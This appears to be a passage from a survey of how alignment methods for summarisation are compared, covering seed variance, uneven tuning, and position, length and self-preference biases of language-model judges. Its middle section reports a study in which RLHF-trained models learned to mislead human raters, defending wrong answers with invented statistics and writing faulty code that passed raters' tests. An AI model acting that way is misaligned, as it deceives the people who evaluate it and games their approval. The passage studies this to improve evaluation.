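Two teams can use the same method and data and still get very different policies. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the pipeline of Stiennon and colleagues with public models of three sizes. They trained each size four times, changing only the random seed, which fixes arbitrary choices such as the order of the training examples.

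Two of the runs at the smallest size, 1 billion parameters, drifted very far from the SFT model, to KL divergences of about 50 and 85. Both received higher rewards than the other runs, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. Some of the summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces. The best policy at the largest size, 6.9 billion parameters, won nearly 80% of the time. A team that had the resources for only one small run might easily have reported that PPO makes summaries much worse.

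The usual margin of error for a win rate covers only the choice of posts and raters, so it leaves out variation between training runs with different random seeds. If win rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, the result from one run has a standard error of at least 4 points as an estimate of the method's average win rate, however many summaries people compare.

Small details that a reader would see only in the code can also change a method's preference rate, just by changing the length of its summaries. Reward whitening is an optional step that rescales the rewards in each training batch by their standard deviation. When Huang and colleagues switched it on, the policies wrote shorter summaries and won less often, but at similar lengths they did about as well as before. Programmers also commonly pad short texts to a fixed length with the same token that marks the end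 of a text. Training code ignores padding, so a model trained this way doesn't learn when to stop and often keeps writing.

Comparing methods at an earlier stage, such as by how well they predict raters' choices, can avoid these problems, but better prediction need not lead to better summaries. Huang and colleagues found that the reward implicit in a DPO model predicted held-out choices less accurately than an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs in the same order, for all three sizes and all four seeds. In Lee and colleagues' study, however, the reward model trained on human labels predicted human choices 79.3% of the time and the one trained on AI labels 74.2%, yet people liked the resulting policies equally.

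Uneven tuning is probably the most common source of unfairness, because researchers tend to know their own method best. The main setting to tune is $\beta$, which controls how far a policy moves from the SFT model it starts from. Rafailov and colleagues say that they barely tuned $\beta$ for DPO, so their results may understate how well it performs. A policy's win rate can rise and then fall as it moves away from the SFT model. If researchers happen to stop method A near its peak and method B past its own, the comparison reflects those stopping points more than the methods themselves.

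A better approach is to train models with each method at several KL divergences and compare the curves of reward against divergence. Rafailov and colleagues did this on a simpler task, writing positive film reviews, where a classifier supplied the true reward. Across 22 training runs of several methods, DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence. They didn't plot these curves for TL;DR, where the true reward is unknown.

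### Eight methods with similar tuning

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) removed many of these differences when they compared DPO with seven related methods that also learn directly from comparisons. On TL;DR, every method started from the same 3-billion-parameter SFT model and used the same preference data. For each method, they tried at least six values of $\beta$, with three or four learning rates.

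Two of the methods, ORPO and ASFT, originally combined SFT and preference training in one stage and had no $\beta$. The researchers split them into two stages and added it. GPT-4o then compared each method's summaries with the references on 500 posts:

| Method | What its training objective uses | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | Example summaries | 35.6% | 59.6% |
| DPO | Gap between the two summaries | 91.2% | 7.8% |
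| IPO | Gap between the two summaries | 91.4% | 8.2% |
| SimPO | Gap between the two summaries | 91.6% | 8.2% |
| ORPO | Gap between the two summaries | 90.2% | 9.2% |
| APO-Zero | Each summary separately | 92.6% | 6.8% |
| NCA | Each summary separately | 91.8% | 7.2% |
| Cal-DPO | Each summary separately | 91.4% | 8.2% |
| ASFT | Each summary separately | 87.2% | 11.8% |

Seven of the eight methods are within 2.4 points of each other, and with 500 posts a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The eighth, ASFT, may be slightly worse. Tuning $\beta$ raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points, which implies that untuned ASFT would have won only about 44% of the time. A paper that used untuned ASFT as a baseline could therefore have reported a large advantage for almost any other method.

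The tuning still wasn't perfectly equal, since DPO had 18 combinations of settings and NCA as many as 48, and the table reports the best result for each. If the researchers chose the settings on the same 500 posts, all the rates are a little too high, and the methods with more combinations gained the most. The models also generated the summaries at a fairly high temperature of 0.9, with a limit of 256 tokens. The SFT model might have done better at a lower temperature, and extra length may account for some of the win rates above 90%.

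These results don't show that the methods are interchangeable, because TL;DR references are easy to beat and differences are hard to see when nearly every method scores above 90%. On general chatbot requests, with an 8-billion-parameter model, the four methods that train on the gap between two responses all beat the four that treat each response separately. On one benchmark, the first group scored 19.0% to 21.5% and the second 13.5% to 17.3%. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that differences appear mainly when a task is neither too easy nor too hard for the model, and they consider TL;DR easy. They didn't test PPO, so their results can't show whether DPO is better than RLHF.

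### Training and testing on the same preferences

Comparing RLHF with SFT by human preference is circular, even with equal data, settings and luck, because RLHF trains a policy to produce what raters like and the evaluation then measures what raters like. If raters share a bias, such as favouring confident wording, the policy can learn to write that way, and its preference rate will rise even if its summaries are no better.

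One can write a rater's approval of a summary as $q + b$, where $q$ is its real quality and $b$ is any appeal that has nothing to do with quality. Suppose the two are independent and normally distributed, and a method simply selects the summaries with the highest approval. The share of the gain in approval that comes from $b$ is then

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2},$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_b$ are the standard deviations of $q$ and $b$. If $b$ varies half as much as $q$, a fifth of the apparent improvement isn't an improvement in quality. Training can do worse than this if misleading raters turns out to be easier than writing better summaries.

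Using different people for the final test helps a little. Lee and colleagues trained their RLHF model on choices made by Stiennon and colleagues' raters and tested it with their own evaluators, so a habit peculiar to the first group couldn't have produced the whole 73%. But new raters don't help with weaknesses in judgement that most people share.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training exploits such weaknesses. They used tasks with known correct answers so they could compare people's approval with the truth. In the question-answering task, a model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to test it. The researchers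 trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of such arguments and the other to general chatbot preferences. For programming, the reward was whether the code passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
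|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the outputs more often after RLHF, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The trained models became better at defending wrong answers, sometimes with invented statistics. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead, the models improved and misled people far less, which suggests the flawed reward was the cause.

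The study covered question answering and programming, not summaries, and people judged one output at a time. The programming result comes from only ten students and is barely significant (p = 0.049). For summaries, the closest case is the policy that Ziegler and colleagues trained in 2019, which copied sentences from the post. Raters liked its summaries much more than the researchers did.

Defenders of preference evaluation can reasonably reply that a summary exists to be useful to people, so people's approval is the intended target, at least where they can check what they are approving. Stiennon and colleagues defined their task as writing summaries that were as good as possible by their own judgement. They also argued that errors in a summary are easy to notice, because people only have to read the original.

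This reply is fairly convincing for TL;DR, where a 500-token post takes under two minutes to read and a rater can then see whether the summary covers the main points. Wen and colleagues' question-answering task was very different, because reading 5,000 tokens in three minutes would require a speed of more than 1,200 words a minute. Even with short texts, though, raters may not check everything they could, and they often miss a wrong number or an invented age. The reply is therefore more convincing for coverage than for accuracy, and less convincing for longer sources.

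A team can measure how much missed faults raise a method's win rate by asking a few people to judge some of the same pairs again, with plenty of time and instructions to check every claim. If the win rate on those pairs falls from 65% to 58%, some of the method's original lead probably came from faults that the first raters missed.

### A fair comparison of two methods

Suppose a team wants to know whether method A is better than method B for summarising short posts. A reasonable design would be:

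1. Start both methods from the same SFT model, and give them the same comparisons and the same posts. If B is SFT itself, spend as many paid hours on writing good examples for B as on collecting comparisons for A.
2. Allow each method the same number of training runs for tuning, say 20, spread over different values of $\beta$. Choose the settings, checkpoint rule and temperature on validation posts, by the same procedure for both. Publish the win rate and KL divergence of every run.
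3. Fix those choices, then train five new policies per method with different seeds. Keep any that fail.
4. Ask all the policies for summaries of the same length, check that they comply, and run any cleaning script on everyone's output.
5. Take 1,000 posts that nobody has used before. For each, draw one of A's policies and one of B's at random, and show the two summaries in random order to a rater who didn't help with the training data. Give 200 of the posts to three raters to measure agreement.
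6. Have trained checkers look for factual errors in both summaries of another 200 posts, without a tight time limit.
7. Calculate the margin of error by resampling the training runs as well as the posts.

Training several policies per method, each with a different seed, makes a comparison of the methods much more precise. If seeds shift each method's win rate with a standard deviation of 4 points, comparing two methods using 1,000 votes on one policy from each would give a 95% margin of about 12 points. Using five policies from each would cut the margin to about 6 points with the same number of votes. Distinguishing a true rate of 55% from 50% would take still more runs, and adding posts would help little.

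Training each method several times takes a lot of compute. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days to train their larger RLHF model once, so ten final policies of that kind would have needed about 3,200, before any tuning. Many teams will have to use smaller models or fewer seeds. A team that can train each method only once can still run a good evaluation, but it should report only that one policy beat another, because a claim about the methods requires repeated training.

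## Using a language model as the judge

A fair comparison of two methods needs more than a thousand human judgements, and many teams now avoid that expense by asking a language model which summary is better. A model judge costs orders of magnitude less than a person, according to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), and needs no recruiting or training. Rafailov and colleagues set the precedent for TL;DR in 2023, when they used GPT-4 as the judge for their main results. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) still cites them when it uses GPT-4 to compare a policy's summaries with the references.

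The resulting preference rate estimates how often a particular model, given a particular prompt, prefers A's summary, rather than how often people do. Judging more posts narrows the margin of error around that rate but doesn't bring it any closer to the human rate.

The prompts also differ between papers. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) asks GPT-5.1 which summary covers the most important points without irrelevant details. It compares summaries of 800 posts, showing each pair in both orders. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) asks GPT-4o to weigh relevance, coherence, consistency and fluency, and allows ties. It uses five random samples of 50 posts, so the margin of error for a win rate near 50% is about 6 points. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) tells its judge to count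 an invented detail heavily against a summary's accuracy, however plausible the detail sounds. A summary with one such detail could easily win under one of these prompts and lose under another.

### The human study in the DPO paper

Rafailov and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgements against human judgements in three matchups, which compared PPO at temperature 0 with DPO, the SFT model and PPO at temperature 1. They chose these matchups to cover a range of quality.

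Twenty-five volunteers, mostly Stanford computer science students, each compared 25 pairs of summaries. One volunteer finished too late to be included, which left 275 judgements for DPO, 125 for SFT and 200 for PPO at temperature 1. The team assigned two people to each pair in the DPO and PPO matchups and one in the SFT matchup. They dropped the judgements, about 1% of the total, where a rater couldn't tell which summary was better.

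GPT-4 judged the summaries under two prompts. With the simple prompt, it was asked the same question as the raters: which summary better summarised the most important points. The concise prompt added that a summary should leave out unimportant details and be "both precise and concise".

| | DPO | SFT | PPO, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements without ties | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
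| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Agreement, two people | 65% | – | 87% |
| Agreement, people and GPT-4 (simple) | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement, people and GPT-4 (concise) | 67% | 79% | 85% |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, so the researchers called it a reasonable proxy. But with a simple prompt, GPT-4 rated DPO slightly behind PPO, while people rated DPO ahead. The researchers had noticed that this prompt led GPT-4 to favour longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. Asking GPT-4 to consider concision raised DPO's win rate by 7 points, to above 50%, whereas people had preferred DPO without that instruction.

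The team used the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were generally closer to the human ones. This was sensible, but they used the same judgements to choose the prompt and to validate it, so the study is a weaker test of the prompt than it seems. The prompt also corrected for a bias in one 2023 version of GPT-4. Using the same question with GPT-5.1, as the 2026 paper does, may correct for a bias that the newer model doesn't have.

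### Why high agreement can still give the wrong ranking

With the concise prompt, GPT-4's win rate for DPO moved closer to the human rate even though its agreement with individual people fell from 70% to 67%. To see how this can happen, let $a$ be the share of pairs where people choose A and the judge chooses B, and let $b$ be the share where the reverse happens. If people prefer A at a rate $p$, then

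$$\text{agreement} = 1-(a+b), \qquad \text{judge's rate for A} = p-(a-b).$$

Agreement depends on the total number of errors, but the preference rate depends on whether they lean towards one method.

Suppose people prefer model A's summary to model B's on 550 of 1,000 pairs. A judge that errs at random on a quarter of the pairs will choose A on about 525, so A still wins, but by less. A second judge errs on only 100 pairs but is biased towards B's style, so 90 of those errors favour B and 10 favour A. It chooses A on 470 pairs and therefore picks the wrong winner, despite agreeing with people on 90% of pairs.

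The DPO study contains an example of this. If its win rates and agreement figures cover the same judgements, GPT-4's disagreements with people went against DPO by about two to one under the simple prompt and were nearly balanced under the concise one. In the comparison between SFT and PPO, however, the disagreements under the concise prompt still went against SFT by about three to one, which is hard to attribute to chance even with only 122 judgements. People chose PPO over SFT 57% of the time and GPT-4 with the concise prompt chose it 68% of the time, so relying on that judge would have greatly exaggerated the gain from RLHF.

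Such errors can reverse a ranking. In a test of search systems, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found that language-model judges placed every system built on a language model above a group of "oracle" systems that human judgements had ranked higher.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that the majority vote of five language-model judges did no better than the best single judge, and that different judges tend to disagree with the human vote on the same pairs.

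### Position and length

A judge's choice can depend on which summary comes first. In 2023, Lee and colleagues showed pairs of summaries to three sizes of PaLM 2 in both orders. On 18% of pairs, the largest model chose the same position both times, which means it switched summaries. The figure was 21% for the middle model and 56% for the smallest. In these cases, the largest model nearly always chose the first summary, and the other two nearly always chose the second.

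The usual fix for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results. This stops either method from benefiting from its position, but it can't show which summary is better when the verdict depends only on position. If a judge gives one-word verdicts and picks the same position in both orders on 56% of pairs, each of those pairs counts as half a win for each method. A method that wins 70% of the remaining pairs then gets only 59% overall. Randomising the order has the same effect on average, but doesn't show how often the verdict depends on position.

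Newer models can be just as biased by the order of the summaries. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, tested three judges on pairs from SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human scores. On 794 pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second, even when the order was swapped. GPT-4o-mini did so on 273 pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 68. All three are small, cheap models, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest ones.

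Length bias also varies between judges. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tested fifteen and found a strong preference for longer text in cheap models and none in frontier ones. A team therefore has to test its own judge, and it can't detect the bias from the judge's votes alone. If a judge responds to a summary's quality $\theta$ plus a bonus $cx$ for its length $x$, its choices depend only on the sum $\theta + cx$, so overrating long summaries produces the same votes as correctly judging long summaries that really are better. On 48 real sets of judgements, every value of $c$ fitted equally well, and collecting more comparisons made no difference. The length-controlled rates discussed earlier avoid this problem by assuming that a method's underlying quality is the same at every length. Human votes or padded copies of the same summary would test for the bias more directly.

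Some of this bias probably comes from people. In *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) examined 14 preference datasets and found that the chosen responses were generally longer than the rejected ones. Ten reward models gave detailed answers an average score of 4.1, ordinary ones 3.2 and concise ones 1.2. But a GPT-4 answer repeated three times in a row lost to the original more than half the time, so length alone was not enough. They recommend comparing each answer with a reference of similar length. Their data were general chatbot requests, so these effects may differ in size for summaries.

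A language model judge that favours detail can penalise a more careful summariser. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) trained a model to avoid unsupported claims, but GPT-4o-mini preferred summaries from SFT and RLHF models. The preferred summaries contained excessive details, some of which the new model left out to reduce the risk of errors.

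### Machine-written summaries

Many TL;DR papers report win rates against human-written references, which is a problem if judges favour machine-written text. *Blind to the Human Touch* tested nine models of up to about 12 billion parameters as judges, showing them pairs of summaries of matched length in both orders. The judges rarely chose the human summary. All but the smallest preferred the machine-written summary more often when it shared fewer words and phrases with the human one. This held even when the summary came from a model with only a billion parameters. When the two summaries were very similar, the judges mostly chose based on the order in which they were shown.

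The study had no human ratings of the same pairs, so it can't show how much of this preference is a mistake. Some of it may be justified, since many of the CNN and Daily Mail references are weak. Low overlap also means the two summaries differ more, which would make any real difference in quality easier to see. Still, a one-billion-parameter model seems unlikely to write better summaries than people nearly every time.

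Larger judges behave differently. Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 rank the summaries that their human raters had ranked. The judges preferred the human summaries to each model's summaries 70% to 95% of the time, slightly more often than the human raters did. The study also had better references, so judge size may not fully explain the difference.

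Even these judges seem to favour their own summaries. Liu and colleagues first excluded each model's scores for its own summaries, then repeated the analysis with them included. Including them reduced Claude's average deficit to human summaries on faithfulness from 0.49 points to 0.26, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude was only one of five judges, so to move the average by 0.23 it must have scored its own summaries about 1.15 points higher than the other judges did. The same calculation gives 0.75 points for GPT on coherence. Part of this could be general leniency rather than self-preference, but a team using a single judge should avoid one that wrote any of the summaries.

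### What people and judges respond to

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, compared the features that predict people's choices on TL;DR with those that predict judges' choices. For each feature they took the pairs where the two summaries differed on it, then calculated

$$\frac{C-D}{C+D+T},$$

where $C$ counts the pairs in which the chosen summary had more of the feature, $D$ those in which it had less, and $T$ those that the judge called a tie. A score of 0.26 for length means that people chose the longer summary about 63% of the time.

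| Feature | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same intent as the post | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Same formality as the post | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Number of facts | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Length | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Coherence | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Invented content | −0.04 | −0.11 | −0.12 |
| Words not in the post | −0.17 | −0.21 | −0.09 |

The order of the features is similar, but both judges respond more strongly to length. They also penalise invented content more than people do, although the effect is still small. Matching people more closely on this point would make them worse judges of summaries. The features overlap, since longer summaries usually contain more facts. GPT-4o also labelled several of the features itself, which may inflate its own scores.

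GPT-4o matched people's choices on 78% of these pairs, Gemini on 72% and Llama 3.1 70B on 71%. Mixtral, an older open model, matched them on only 53%.

The newest figures come from Liu and colleagues, who compared each judge with the majority of three raters:

| Judge | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 82.5% | 78.3% | 75.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 81.7% | 76.8% | 77.6% |
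| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5% | 73.4% | 75.2% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 78.8% | 77.5% | 72.1% | 74.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 79.2% | 76.8% | 71.5% | 72.2% |

These are good results, given how often raters disagree with each other. But a third of the pairs compared a human summary with a model's, and people usually preferred the human one. Agreement is probably lower when both summaries come from similar policies, as they do in comparisons of alignment methods. Stronger models released since then may agree with raters more often on summaries.

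### Combining human and model judgements

Zhang and colleagues designed BayesJudge to combine human and language-model judgements without treating either as the truth. For each pair of summaries, it estimates how strongly the evidence favours A, how likely a tie is, and how strongly the model judge favours one position. It also estimates each human rater's typical errors. It outputs the probabilities of A winning, B winning and a tie.

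Judging both orders lets the method separate the preference for A from the preference for a position. Let $\ell_{AB}$ be the log-odds that the judge chooses A over B when A comes first, and $\ell_{BA}$ the log-odds when A comes second. The strength of preference $\theta$ and the position bias $\beta$ are

$$\theta = \frac{\ell_{AB}+\ell_{BA}}{4}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\ell_{AB}-\ell_{BA}}{4}.$$

If the log-odds are 3 with A first and −1 with A second, then $\theta$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 1, so the judge slightly prefers A but has a stronger preference for whichever summary comes first. We couldn't separate these two effects with only one order.

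The SummEval data came from three experts and five crowd workers, and each label was A, B or a tie. The researchers hid one rater's labels at a time and predicted them from the other raters and GPT-4o-mini.

| Evidence used | Accuracy on experts | Accuracy on crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| People and judge | 65.3% | 42.3% |
| Judge only | 59.5% | 39.2% |
| People only | 43.7% | 68.9% |

Adding the judge made the method much better at predicting experts' preferences and much worse at predicting crowd workers' preferences. Without the judge, the consensus mostly reflects the crowd workers' views because they outnumber the experts. The judge's verdicts move the consensus towards the experts' view. A team therefore has to decide whose preferences it wants to predict before it can say whether adding the judge helped.

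BayesJudge's stated uncertainty tends to be higher for pairs on which people disagree more. Human disagreement, measured on an entropy scale from 0 to about 1.10, averaged 0.42 in the fifth of pairs where BayesJudge was most certain and 0.84 in the fifth where it was least certain. A team could send the uncertain pairs to people, though that would miss cases where the judge is confident but wrong. BayesJudge also corrects only for position, so a judge's bias towards longer summaries would still be counted as a difference in quality. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested whether its probabilities improve decisions about models.

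### When a human sample is still needed

A model judge is good enough for much of the work before a final evaluation, such as tuning settings or finding a training run that has gone wrong. In the DPO study, human and GPT-4 judgements both clearly showed that PPO did badly at temperature 1. A model judge may also be enough to detect a large difference between two methods whose summaries are similar in style and length, if the team has already checked the judge on that kind of text.

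Checking whether the judge favours one method more than people do requires human judgements. Suppose people and the judge compare the same 200 pairs of summaries and agree on 80% of them. The difference between the judge's preference rate and people's then has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If the check finds no difference, a 70% preference rate from the judge is safe evidence of which method people prefer, but a 53% rate is not. The team should repeat the check when it changes the judge, the prompt or the type of document.

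When two models are close, evaluators can use a sample of human judgements to correct the judge's win rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, uncorrected judgements could put models in the wrong order. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, however, the uncorrected ranking was already largely right, and correcting it with a limited human sample added noise.

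Correction also leaves most of the human work to be done. When preference rates are near 50%, 80% agreement between the judge and people corresponds to a correlation of 0.6 between their votes. Even with unlimited judge votes, the best linear correction then reduces the number of human votes needed by only $0.6^2$, or 36%. Detecting a true rate of 55% would take about 500 human comparisons instead of 780.

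People should make the final comparison when one of the summaries is human-written, or when a model related to the judge supplied the training labels. In RLAIF, for example, if the labelling model also judged the summaries, a win would mainly show that training had worked as intended. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by using human raters.
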